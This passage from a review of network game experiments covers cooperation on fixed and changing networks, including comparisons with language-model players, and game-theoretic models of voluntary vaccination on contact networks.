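Suppose everyone follows this rule and 60 per cent cooperate at first. In the next round, a share 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.75 of the cooperators cooperate again and a share 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.09 of the defectors switch to cooperation, so 49 per cent cooperate. Cooperation then falls to 38, 31 and 26 per cent in the following rounds and settles at about 21 per cent.

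This calculation does not include the number of neighbours or the payoffs. The probabilities change linearly with x, so a player with two neighbours and a player with 16 respond in the same way on average. In the simulations, cooperation was practically the same on a lattice, on a random network, on a scale-free network and in a population where anyone could meet anyone. Adding players who nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect changed the level of cooperation, but the level was still the same across networks.

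The prediction has two limits. First, the simulated populations settle within about ten rounds, while the pupils' cooperation kept falling slowly, perhaps because some conditional cooperators became habitual defectors. Second, the rule's numbers come from a single set of payoffs. People may well respond differently when cooperating requires a smaller sacrifice or brings a larger benefit, and the model cannot predict how.

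### Rings on which cooperation held

Death-birth updating, a model in which players copy their neighbours, favours cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k. *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) tested this condition by placing people on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so that k was 2, 4 or 6. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points. After every round, participants learned what each neighbour had done and earned.

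The first experiment used only k = 2 and b/c = 6. In it, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. In seven groups, everyone kept the same position, and cooperation stayed high, with no significant trend over time. In the other six, the computer reshuffled positions every round, and cooperation declined. The gap in cooperation in the second half of the game was statistically significant, though not strongly so (p ≈ 0.04).

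The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and ran four groups for each of the nine combinations of b/c and k. It also ran reshuffled groups for the three combinations in which b/c exceeds k (b/c = 4 with k = 2, b/c = 6 with k = 2, and b/c = 6 with k = 4). Groups averaged 24 people and played 15 rounds, but participants did not know how many rounds there would be. When b/c exceeded k and neighbours stayed the same, cooperation dipped at first and then held steady. It kept declining when b/c was equal to or less than k, and also in the reshuffled groups. In the last round, groups with b/c above k cooperated more than groups with b/c equal to k, which cooperated no more than groups with b/c below k.

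The reason appears to be assortment. Cooperators soon had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors had when b/c exceeded k, but not otherwise. On a ring with k = 2 and b/c = 6, a cooperator between two cooperators earns 120 − 20 = 100 points, while a defector at the edge of the cluster earns 60 and one further away earns nothing. A defector inside the cluster earns 120, but few defectors are in that position if cooperators mostly stay together. Accordingly, defectors earned significantly more than cooperators when b/c was at most k, but not when it was higher.

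The three favourable combinations also have high values of b/c, so people might have cooperated more because cooperation was worth more. When Rand and colleagues controlled for this, the difference in the last round was only just significant, but the difference in assortment remained strong.

The theory's exact thresholds for these groups are higher than k. On a ring of 24 they are 2.2 for k = 2, 5.5 for k = 4 and 11 for k = 6. A b/c of 6 with k = 4 therefore only just meets the condition, and would fall short in a group of 15, the smallest in the experiment. The evidence is strongest for the ring with two neighbours. The experiment doesn't show what happens on networks other than rings, or over hundreds of rounds.

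### Explaining the earlier failures

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed networks because their payoffs were too low for the number of neighbours. To compare games like those in Spain, which have no single benefit and cost, they use a more general ratio. Let R be the payoff of two cooperators, P that of two defectors, T that of a defector who meets a cooperator, and S that of a cooperator who meets a defector. The ratio is

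(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

The benefit-to-cost ratio is b/c in the donation game and 17/3, or 5.67, in a game with payoffs of 10, 7 and 0. Averaging over a population in which half the players cooperate gives the same number. Cooperating costs 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, or 1.5 on average. A neighbour's cooperation is worth 7 to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, or 8.5 on average, and 8.5/1.5 is 5.67.

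| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio above k? | Did cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices of 16 people | 4 | 3 | No | No |
| Lattice of 169 people | 8 | 5.67 | No | No |
| Five networks of 24 people | 5 | 2.67 | No | No |
| Cassar's networks of 18 people | 4 on average | 4 | No | No |
| Lattice of 625 pupils | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | No |
| Scale-free network of 604 pupils | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | No |
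| Rings, three combinations | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |

The results from the two networks of pupils do not fit this pattern. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. Because people in the same network influence one another, the 1,229 pupils provide only two independent observations, compared with 48 in the online experiment on rings. Rand and colleagues also suggest that pupils may have experimented more than older participants.

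An experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel is another partial exception. Cooperation did not persist, even though b/c was 5 and participants in some groups had four neighbours. Participants did not know the payoffs and had to work them out from the results, which probably led them to try different actions.

In the theory, more experimenting makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the online groups where b/c exceeded k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other groups. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, cooperation requires b/c to exceed 3.35 on a ring with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. The pupils' ratio was 5.67, not far above 4.99, so a moderately higher rate of experimenting might have prevented cooperation.

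The objection about single runs seems weaker, because cooperation fell in nearly the same way on both networks, and one would expect a lattice of 625 people to contain some regions where it held up if the conditions were right. A better explanation may be that the ratio of 5.67 is based on averages. Within a cluster of cooperators, cooperating costs 3 per neighbour and a neighbour's cooperation is worth 7, a ratio of only 2.33. A pupil surrounded by four cooperators could raise their earnings from 28 to 40 by defecting, and clusters have to withstand this temptation for cooperation to last. On a ring with two neighbours and b/c = 6, defecting among cooperators raises earnings from 100 to 120.

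### A copying rule for people who do not copy

The condition b/c > k assumes that players copy successful neighbours, but experiments on lattices have found little sign that people do. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, stress that the case for networks as a source of cooperation depends crucially on this assumption. This leaves open why the condition predicted what people did on rings.

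Part of the answer is that copying neighbours and cooperating conditionally are hard to tell apart. The proofs assume that payoffs barely affect who is copied. A player who copies a neighbour almost at random will cooperate with a probability close to the share of neighbours who cooperate, which looks like conditional cooperation. Earnings would affect each choice so slightly that the effect could easily go unnoticed. Pure copying does not explain the moodiness, however. If people were only copying, those who had just defected would copy cooperators as readily as anyone else, but in these experiments they did not.

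Rand and colleagues offer another reason. A cooperator pays ck and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so when b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost. People who will cooperate as long as they do no worse than if everyone defected would then continue in exactly the cases where the copying rule predicts it. This explanation fits the rings but not the pupils. With payoffs of 10, 7 and 0, a cooperator can never earn less than someone in a group of defectors, so the pupils should have cooperated readily, but they didn't.

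People who look slightly ahead could also produce a condition of this kind. Suppose a player and everyone nearby have been cooperating, and the player considers defecting once. On a ring, this saves 10k points. In the next round, each neighbour sees that one of their k neighbours has defected. If they follow the Madrid rule, each one's probability of cooperating falls by 0.62/k, so the player can expect to lose the cooperation of 0.62 neighbours, worth 0.62b points.

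With two neighbours, defecting saves 20 points and loses 12 when b is 20, 25 when b is 40 and 37 when b is 60. It saves 40 points with four neighbours and 60 with six, and loses at most 37 in either case. A pupil on the lattice gains 12 points by defecting and loses about 4. Looking one round ahead, defection is therefore unattractive with two neighbours and b/c of 4 or 6, close to neutral with four neighbours and b/c of 6, and attractive everywhere else, including on the pupils' lattice. This is only an illustration, because it borrows a response that people showed in a different game and ignores all later rounds. But it suggests that reciprocity between players who keep the same neighbours can produce a threshold that rises with k, without any payoff-based copying.

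*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) looks for learning rules that lead to moody behaviour. It simulates players who start out moody and lets their tendencies change over time under several rules. Of these, only reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked well for them, reproduced all the experimental results.

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which players combine copying with learning from experience. At each update, a player either copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for high earners, or tries the opposite action for a while. After the trial, the player keeps the new action if it earned more than the old one and otherwise switches back.

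Cooperation depends strongly on the length of the trial. In a short trial, defecting earns more because neighbours have no time to react. In a long one, neighbours begin to copy the player, so someone who tries cooperating ends up among more cooperators and someone who tries defecting ends up among more defectors. Cooperation nearly disappears with short trials, and as trials get longer, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c needed for cooperation falls towards k, the number of neighbours. This threshold drops below k if players experiment less when they are doing well. It was below 2 when each player had four neighbours and trials lasted 500 steps, with one player updating per step.

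The model also reproduces the moody pattern, because a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours has evidence that cooperating works, while a defector with many cooperating neighbours has evidence that defecting does no harm. The model's players switch spontaneously from cooperation to defection more often when b/c is at most k than when it is higher, as players did on the rings. Players in the model judge a trial by their own earnings, so these influence their choices more than their neighbours' earnings do, as Kirchkamp and Nagel found in their experiment.

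Hou and colleagues compare only such general features with the data, not levels of cooperation. They also say that the experiments by Traulsen and by Rand both met the condition b/c > k but produced opposite results. By Rand and colleagues' figures, however, Traulsen's game had a ratio of 3 and four neighbours, so it did not meet the condition, and the simpler theory accounts for the contrast. The results from the pupils in Aragón are harder to explain, and nobody has yet shown that the model's trial-and-error learning would produce the same decline on their two networks.

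### Language models in the same experiments

Two studies repeated these designs with language models, the programs behind chatbots, in place of people. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, used the rings of Rand and colleagues and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to behave like humans. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the payoffs or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded to both, but in the 50-round game it cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round, the opposite of what the students did. Both models are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

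Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reran the Aragón experiment with nine downloadable models, using the same two networks and payoffs. Cooperation varied widely between models. They chose Meta's Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because its average cooperation rate on the lattice was closest to the pupils'. Like the pupils, Llama 4 cooperated less and less at first, then settled at a similar rate on both networks. The scale-free network is the fairer test because the model was chosen for its match on the lattice. On the scale-free network, Llama 4 cooperated 31 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the pupils.

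The model matched individual behaviour less well. On the lattice, the standard deviation of cooperation rates between players was 7 percentage points for the model and 17 for the pupils. The model's players often reacted more sharply than the pupils to the number of cooperating neighbours, and after defecting on the lattice they responded in the opposite direction to the pupils. Replacing a fifth of the model's players with ones that chose at random brought the round-to-round swings on the fixed networks closer to the pupils', but did not remove the differences in how players responded to their neighbours.

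## Experiments in which players choose their partners

On a fixed network, a player can only punish a defecting neighbour by defecting too. Because one choice usually applies to all neighbours, this also hurts those who cooperated. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour gains 100, and one of the player's five neighbours defects. If the player responds by defecting, all five miss out on 100 points, whereas cutting the link to the defector, where that is allowed, takes those points only from the defector.

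The threat of losing links also makes defection less attractive. A player with five cooperating neighbours earns 250 points a round by cooperating and 500 by defecting. If three of the five then cut their links, further defection earns only 200. A cooperator keeps all five links and may attract more, each worth 50 points a round if the new partner cooperates too. Even someone who cares only about points can therefore earn more by cooperating, provided that enough rounds remain and enough neighbours respond. In the proofs about changing links, by contrast, links form and break regardless of how anyone behaves.

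*Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) compared fixed networks with networks in which players could break a link after each interaction. Players who could break links cooperated more. They mostly broke links with defectors, which left clusters mainly of cooperators.

### How quickly links change

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, placed 785 people in 40 networks. Some networks stayed fixed, and the computer reshuffled others every round. In the rest, the computer picked pairs at random after each round and let one member of each pair make or cut the link between them. In a group of 20, the slow version picked 10 per cent of all pairs, or about one decision per player each round, and the quick version picked 30 per cent, or about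 three.

Cooperation declined on the fixed, reshuffled and slowly changing networks, but stayed high on the quickly changing ones. Players tended to cut links with defectors and make links with cooperators. Losing links also seems to have changed behaviour, since Harvard (2011) reported that shunned non-cooperators were twice as likely to turn cooperative.

These results seemed to support theories in which changing partners helps only above some critical speed. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) tested many more speeds and found no such threshold. Their 24 players could see everybody's last five choices, decide for themselves whom to approach or drop, and refuse proposals. Each game had 12 rounds, and players could make up to one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth. One change every three rounds,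 or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. Further increases in speed helped less and less.

When players could change partners every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game, then fell in the last rounds to the level of fixed networks. A good record matters little when few rounds remain, so many players had probably cooperated to keep and attract partners. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that when links could change, players' switches to cooperation depended little on what their current neighbours did. They suggest that here too, players may have been trying to attract new partners.

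### Avoiding defectors without cutting them off

Wang, Suri and Watts measured assortment by comparing the number of links between cooperators with the number expected if the same players were placed at random in the network. Cooperators had more links to each other, and fewer to defectors, than expected by chance. Punishment played little part in this. Only 10 per cent of all changes to links were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' proposals. Cooperators mostly avoided new links with defectors, and defectors seldom proposed links to cooperators.

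The payoffs help explain this. A cooperator gained 4 points a round by adding a cooperating partner but saved only 1 by dropping a defector, and either move used up one of the player's permitted changes. Defectors earned a point from each other, so they had no reason to cut links. The researchers then ran 12 more games in which both cooperators and defectors scored lower against a defector than before.

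| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators, each | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator who meets a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector who meets a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Two defectors, each | 1 | −1 |
| Cuts as a share of all changes | 10% | 22% |

With the modified payoffs, seven of the nine games with changing links had more than 90 per cent cooperation in nine of the 12 rounds. Cooperation also lasted until closer to the end.

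Under the original payoffs, the network often became almost complete by the fourth round when players could make three or five changes a round. Cooperators then had nobody left to add and could have cut links with defectors at no loss, but they defected instead. For a cooperator with 23 neighbours, three of whom defect, cutting those three links raises earnings from 77 points a round to 80, while defecting raises them to 143. Under the modified payoffs, defecting would still earn 137, but defectors could now expect others to cut links with them.

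Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the games, so each person played about 21 times on average. Wang, Suri and Watts adjusted for experience in their analysis, but people who play only once may be slower to see the benefits of a good record.

### Too much change

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) ran sessions that averaged 17 players and 15 rounds, and each of the 1,529 participants played only once. A cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. As in the 2011 experiment, the computer picked pairs of players, and one member of each pair decided whether the two would be connected, without needing the other's consent. The share of pairs picked each round varied from 0 to 100 per cent across nine settings, with ten sessions at each.

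Cooperation began at about 65 per cent in every condition. It held up best when the computer picked 70 per cent of pairs, and declined when the computer picked none, 30 per cent or all of them. When the computer picked few pairs, players took any link they could get, including links to defectors. When it picked the most pairs, cooperators cut many of these links, but defectors kept making new ones, and some cooperators gave up and defected. Cooperators cut links with defectors faster than new ones formed only when the computer picked between 70 and 90 per cent of pairs.

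Because new links don't need both players' consent, cooperators can separate themselves from defectors only so far. Suppose defectors always want a link with a cooperator and cooperators never want one with a defector. When the computer picks such a pair, each member is equally likely to decide. In the long run, about half of all possible links between cooperators and defectors will exist, however quickly links change. If new links needed consent, as in the games of Wang, Suri and Watts, these links would eventually disappear. This difference may be why faster change never reduced cooperation in their games.

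Shirado and colleagues also estimated how people responded to their neighbours. Cooperators were more likely than not to switch to defection when fewer than 42 per cent of their neighbours cooperated, and defectors to switch to cooperation only when more than 86 per cent did. If cooperators and defectors had the same mix of neighbours, these responses would lower cooperation from 65 per cent to about 16 per cent. Cooperation can last only if cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, and people can bring this about by choosing their links.

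The exact best speed is uncertain. Shirado and colleagues put more weight on the rise and fall of cooperation than on the peak at 70 per cent. Their result at 30 per cent conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which cooperation held at that speed.

### Knowing who defected

In all these experiments, players knew something about others' past actions, so they may have cooperated because of their reputations and not because links could change. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015) varied how much players knew. Its 243 participants played in groups of 17 to 25, starting on a ring with four neighbours each. The payoffs were 10, 7 and 0, as in the Spanish experiments on fixed networks. In each of 25 rounds, players could cut any links and propose up to five new ones.

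Depending on the session, players saw everyone's last five, three or one actions, or none. Without these records, they knew how many neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, and cooperation quickly declined. With records, cooperation lasted, and links between cooperators survived longer when the records were longer. Players seemed to judge others by combining their last action with their average over the actions shown.

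With these payoffs, a cooperator loses nothing by being linked to a defector, yet the vast majority of participants cut such links. In the games of Wang, Suri and Watts, a cooperator did lose by being linked to a defector, but participants rarely cut links. One difference is that cutting a link in those games used up a chance to add a partner, while players here could cut any number of links and still propose five new ones.

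Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, varied whether players saw the past actions of everybody or only of their neighbours, and whether they saw who was linked to whom. According to the University of Cambridge, cooperation was almost twice as high when players saw everybody's past actions. Showing the network as well did not change total cooperation, but cooperators then formed their own community, where they cooperated more and earned more than the defectors did in theirs.

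Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, reached a different conclusion in an experiment with 2,675 people. They varied whether the network was fixed or changing, whether clustering was high or low, and whether players saw the reputations of all, some or none of their possible new partners. When players could change links every round, cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent within two or three rounds, however many reputations they saw. The researchers concluded that reputation affects whom people choose but that changing links alone drives cooperation.

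In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) replied that even the players without reputations knew what each current partner had done in the last round, both when they chose an action and when they cut a link. A defector could therefore expect to lose partners. The objection is convincing, because changing links failed to sustain cooperation only in the one experiment that hid this information.

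Both sides agree that players can sustain cooperation if they know which partner defected and can drop that partner, and that further information made little difference in their own experiments. Cuesta and colleagues cite Gallo and Yan in support, which is odd because people in Gallo and Yan's experiment cooperated much more when everyone's record was visible. A possible explanation is that records of strangers matter less when nearly everyone cooperates. A random replacement for a defector is likely to cooperate if 95 per cent of people do, but not if only 40 per cent do.

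Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) studied unreliable records in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*. Groups of 12 played at least 25 rounds, and in some groups the action others saw was not always the one the player had chosen. This lowered cooperation significantly, while faster changes of links raised it only slightly. When links changed quickly, players gave apparent defectors the benefit of the doubt, so defectors stayed linked to cooperators and clusters of cooperators did not form. When links changed slowly, players relied more on defecting in return, but uncertainty made them less willing to do that too. Some players also exploited the uncertainty by defecting after building a good record.

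### Wealth, hesitation and personality

Partners may differ in what they can offer as well as in how they behave. In an online experiment, 1,080 people played in 40 networks, where they could replace one partner every three rounds. In some networks everyone started with equal wealth, and in others starting wealth was unequal. In half of the networks, a gift was worth more to its recipient if the giver was rich. Unequal starting wealth raised cooperation. When rich partners' gifts were worth more, people gave more to the rich, and wealth affected their choice of new partners more than twice as strongly. About 15 per cent of participants ended up with no partners. This was most common in networks with both kinds of inequality, even though people there cooperated more.

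In a 2015 experiment by Nishi and colleagues, with 1,462 people in 80 sessions, the initial distribution of wealth mattered little, but people cooperated less when they could see their neighbours' wealth.

Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, re-analysed the data from that 2015 experiment to see whether hesitation predicts what people do next. Slow cooperators were more likely than quick ones to defect in the next round, and slow defectors were more likely than quick ones to start cooperating. Slow defectors also turned down 16 per cent of offers to link with a cooperator, compared with 10 per cent for quick defectors, even though a defector can only gain from such a link. Some defectors may therefore be undecided rather than determined to exploit others, and cutting them off could remove people who were about to cooperate. These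 findings are only correlations, and nobody in the experiment acted on decision times.

Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, simulated players with different personalities, without human participants. Agreeable players were more willing to cooperate with someone new, and extraverted players wanted more partners. Both players lost 2 points a round for each link they shared, so two defectors who stayed linked each had a net loss of 1 point. Agreeable players earned more than others when everyone's choices depended mainly on how a partner had treated them, and less when choices depended mainly on personality. Extraverted players usually benefited from the trait, but in populations with few agreeable players it left them more exposed to exploitation. These results follow from the rules the researchers gave the players and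 don't show whether real personalities work this way.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2025), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues had groups of eight language models play 16 rounds while the links between them changed. Mistral cooperated almost always and Phi3 about a third of the time. Prompts that told the models to maximise their own wealth raised average cooperation from 65 to 89 per cent. The study had no comparison on fixed networks, so it is unclear whether changing links made the models more cooperative.

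### When ties are hard to cut

In these experiments, a player could drop a partner with a click and often find another in the same round. Outside the laboratory, an employee who leaves a dishonest employer may lose months of pay, and a firm may have only one possible supplier. If someone would lose more by replacing a partner than by putting up with the partner's defection, the threat to leave is not credible. Players cut few links under Wang, Suri and Watts's original payoffs, which suggests that even a small loss can discourage people from leaving. Learning about possible partners can also take effort, and *Know Thy Neighbor*, an experiment on changing networks, indicates that cooperation can decline when people have to pay for this information.

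Moving away from defectors sustains cooperation less well than cutting links to them. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a grid while playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. Being able to move made no noticeable difference to cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds because those at the edge stopped tolerating defectors. A player who moves away from a defector also leaves any cooperators nearby, and the defector can follow.

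People who cannot cut a tie may still be able to treat each partner differently. According to Northwestern's summary of the 2018 experiment by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, cooperation was as high on fixed networks as on changing ones when players chose a separate action for each partner. For example, two neighbouring farmers who will never move can still stop lending tools to each other. This does not work for goods that reach every neighbour at once. A household that heats its flat, for example, also warms the flats on both sides, even if one of those neighbours never turns on the radiators.

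## Vaccination decisions on contact networks

A vaccinated person protects everyone they would otherwise have infected, so those contacts have less reason to vaccinate. For people who consider only their own risk, vaccination is therefore a strategic substitute, as is software that stops a computer from passing on viruses.

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, modelled parents who decide whether to vaccinate their children against a disease that is always circulating. Their model has no network, so anyone may meet anyone. R0 is the number of people one case infects when nobody is protected, and r is the cost of vaccination, including feared side effects, divided by the cost of catching the disease.

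When the disease circulates at a steady level, each case infects one other person on average, so only 1 in R0 people can still be susceptible. All of them are unvaccinated. If a share p of the population is vaccinated, susceptible people make up 1/(R0(1 − p)) of the rest. In the model, this is also an unvaccinated person's chance of never catching the disease, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)). Parents are indifferent when this risk equals r, which gives the equilibrium coverage:

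p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

If R0 is 3 and r is 0.1, coverage settles at 63 per cent, just short of the 67 per cent (1 − 1/R0) above which the disease dies out. At 63 per cent, a tenth of the unvaccinated still catch it. If an infection counts as a loss of 1, everyone then has an expected loss of 0.1. At 67 per cent, vaccinated people would still lose 0.1 and the others would lose nothing. The average loss would fall by a third and nobody would be worse off, but the whole gain would go to the unvaccinated.

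In *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, Balabanova and Duong (2024) let a share ε of the population change its behaviour together. With Bauch and Earn's infection risk, the paper's equation gives a coverage of 1 − (1 − ε)/(R0(1 − r)). In the example, coverage is 67 per cent when ε is 0.1, because a group that size takes into account the protection its members give one another, which a single family is far too small to do.

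Vaccine scares raise r. If r exceeds 1 − 1/R0, nobody vaccinates, because refusing is the better choice even when everyone else refuses. Restoring coverage afterwards is harder, because the incentive to vaccinate fades as coverage approaches its old level. If r returns to 0.1 in the example, vaccinating brings a gain of 0.57 when nobody else is vaccinated but only 0.07 when 60 per cent are. Bauch and Earn add that scares tend to reduce uptake more for more infectious diseases. By the formula, this is true of scares severe enough to stop vaccination altogether, which lower coverage from 93 per cent to zero if R0 is 15, but only from 63 per cent to zero if R0 is 3. A milder scare that raises r from 0.1 to 0.5 has a larger effect on the less infectious disease, lowering coverage from 63 to 33 per cent, but only from 93 to 87 per cent for the more infectious one.

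According to the review *Game theoretic modelling of infectious disease dynamics and intervention methods* (2019), game-theoretic models generally predict that voluntary vaccination cannot eradicate a disease. Yet smallpox was eradicated by 1980 with vaccination voluntary in many places.

### Vaccinating around a case

Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, suggested that contact networks could explain this. They simulated 5,000 people with an average of ten contacts each, on a random network where infection spreads only along links. Every day, each unvaccinated person compares the risk of the vaccine with the risk from contacts who have symptoms. A sick contact has a 2 per cent chance per day of passing on the disease, which kills 30 per cent of those who catch it. People believe that the vaccine kills one person in a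 thousand.

One day's exposure to one sick contact carries a 0.6 per cent risk of death, six times the risk from the vaccine. Everyone in contact with a case therefore vaccinates immediately, and the outbreak soon ends. In a well-mixed population, the risk at the start of an outbreak is tiny for everyone, so nobody vaccinates. On the network, the risk is zero for most people but high for the few in contact with a case, and vaccinating those few stops the disease.

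Perisic and Bauch then gave people more contacts and lowered the risk from each to keep the total risk the same. With 100 contacts, one day's exposure to a sick contact brings a 0.06 per cent risk of death, which is less than the risk from the vaccine. People therefore wait until a second contact falls ill, and by then the first may have infected others. With these payoffs, people with more than about 57 contacts don't vaccinate when only one contact is sick. In the simulations, voluntary vaccination failed to contain the disease above a certain number of contacts, and it spread until almost everybody had either caught it or vaccinated.

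Smallpox usually spreads through prolonged face-to-face contact, so few people are at risk from each case. When Perisic and Bauch used realistic figures for smallpox and its vaccine, voluntary vaccination contained the outbreak for every number of contacts per person they could simulate. Measles can linger in the air, so its spread is closer to the well-mixed model.

The simulations assume that people show symptoms as soon as they become infectious, that the vaccine works at once and that contacts never change. Perisic and Bauch expect voluntary vaccination to fail more easily if people spread the disease before they have symptoms, or if contacts change quickly. The history of smallpox is an imperfect test of voluntary vaccination, since some Indian states made vaccination compulsory.

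### Copying the lucky

Flu returns every year, so people can see how their neighbours fared last season. *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks* (Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2011) simulates players who use this information to decide whether to copy a neighbour's vaccination choice. A vaccinated player loses c, a player who catches flu loses 1, and an unvaccinated player who stays healthy loses nothing. After each season, a player looks at a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour the better the neighbour did relative to the player.

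The better players are at copying others who did well, the fewer of them vaccinate, until coverage falls below the Nash equilibrium. This is because they compare outcomes rather than risks, and someone who skips the vaccine and stays healthy does better than any vaccinated player, however cheap the vaccine is.

If c is 0.1, a vaccinated player does 0.1 worse than an unvaccinated neighbour who avoids flu and 0.9 better than one who catches it. If players respond in proportion to these differences, coverage stops changing when a tenth of the unvaccinated catch flu, as in the Nash equilibrium. If they always copy whoever did better, they ignore the size of the difference, so coverage stops changing only when half of the unvaccinated catch flu. With the equations in the review *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) and an R0 of 3, moving from the first rule to the second in a well-mixed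 population lowers coverage from 65 to 54 per cent and raises the share of people who catch flu from 3.5 to 23 per cent.

The result depends on the copying rule. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) uses a more general formula for the chance of switching and finds that copying can bring coverage close to the best level for society. Recent models, including *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (2025), still often assume that people copy results.

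In Fu and colleagues' network model, most players vaccinated when the cost of vaccination was low, but coverage collapsed once the cost passed a critical level. Compared with a well-mixed population, a network therefore raises coverage when the cost is low and reduces it when the cost is high. *Statistical physics of vaccination* reports that both effects are stronger on networks with hubs.

Copying also creates clusters. In the prisoner's dilemma, clusters protect cooperators from defectors, but a cluster of vaccinated people protects fewer unvaccinated people than the same number spread around the network would, because those in the middle have only vaccinated contacts. The review describes a version in which players also feel pressure to do what most of their neighbours do. This pressure raises coverage when the vaccine is cheap, but when it is expensive, vaccinated players form larger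 clusters that fail to stop the disease.

### Who should be vaccinated and who wants to be

A hub is more likely to catch a disease and can pass it to more people, so self-interest and the public interest both favour vaccinating hubs. But in the shared-good games, hubs often have less reason to contribute. A neighbour who doesn't clear the snow does no harm, whereas every unvaccinated neighbour adds to the risk of infection.

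*Statistical physics of vaccination* gives an example in which each infected contact passes on the disease with a probability of 20 per cent and vaccination costs 0.7 times as much as infection. A person wants the vaccine only if their risk of infection exceeds 70 per cent, which takes at least six infected contacts, since five give a risk of 67 per cent and six give 74 per cent. Few people on a random network with an average of six contacts have that many infected ones, but hubs on a scale-free network do. Diseases normally spread more easily on scale-free networks, but in this model voluntary vaccination contained the epidemic better on the scale-free network than on the random one.

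*The Evolutionary Vaccination Dilemma in Complex Networks* (2013) models players who copy one another's vaccination choices after each flu season. If the vaccine is perfect, coverage is higher on scale-free networks than on random ones. If it often fails, coverage can be lower on scale-free networks, because hubs then spread the disease faster and benefit less from vaccination.

Galeotti and Rogers (2013), in *Strategic Immunization and Group Structure*, show that a planner who wants to eradicate a disease should divide the vaccine equally between two groups if people mostly meet people from their own group, and concentrate it on one group if they mostly meet people from the other group.

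Suppose the two groups are equally large and R0 is 3. If people meet only members of their own group, each group needs 67 per cent coverage to prevent an epidemic. If they meet only members of the other group, infections alternate between the groups, so vaccinating 89 per cent of one group and nobody in the other is enough and takes a third fewer doses.

When people decide for themselves whether to vaccinate, two identical groups whose members mostly meet people from the other group can end up with very different vaccination rates. If one group vaccinates heavily, the other is fairly safe and has little reason to vaccinate, so the first group has a reason to continue. The six firms on the bipartite network split into producers and idle firms in the same way. Galeotti and Rogers warn that an observer who ignores how the groups mix may overestimate how different they are.

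The age group that most wants a vaccine may not be the one whose vaccination does the most good. Flu is most dangerous to elderly people, but vaccinating young people, who spread it most, protects the elderly best. In a laboratory game published in 2012, young players had a larger effect on the spread of the disease than elderly players. More elderly than young players got vaccinated when players earned money for their own points, but more young than elderly players did when they earned money for the group's points. Players thus understood whose vaccination would do the most good, but mostly acted on this when they shared in the group's benefit.

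### A free-riding experiment

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) looked for free riding directly. They had 269 students at Rutgers University play 24 rounds in groups of eight to ten. Each round, players could buy a flu vaccine for 20 or 60 points that halved both their chance of infection and the loss from it. Without the vaccine, a young player who was infected lost 100 points, and an elderly player lost 150 or 400. A table showed players how the risk of infection depended on the number of people vaccinated, and after each round they learned how many had bought the vaccine.

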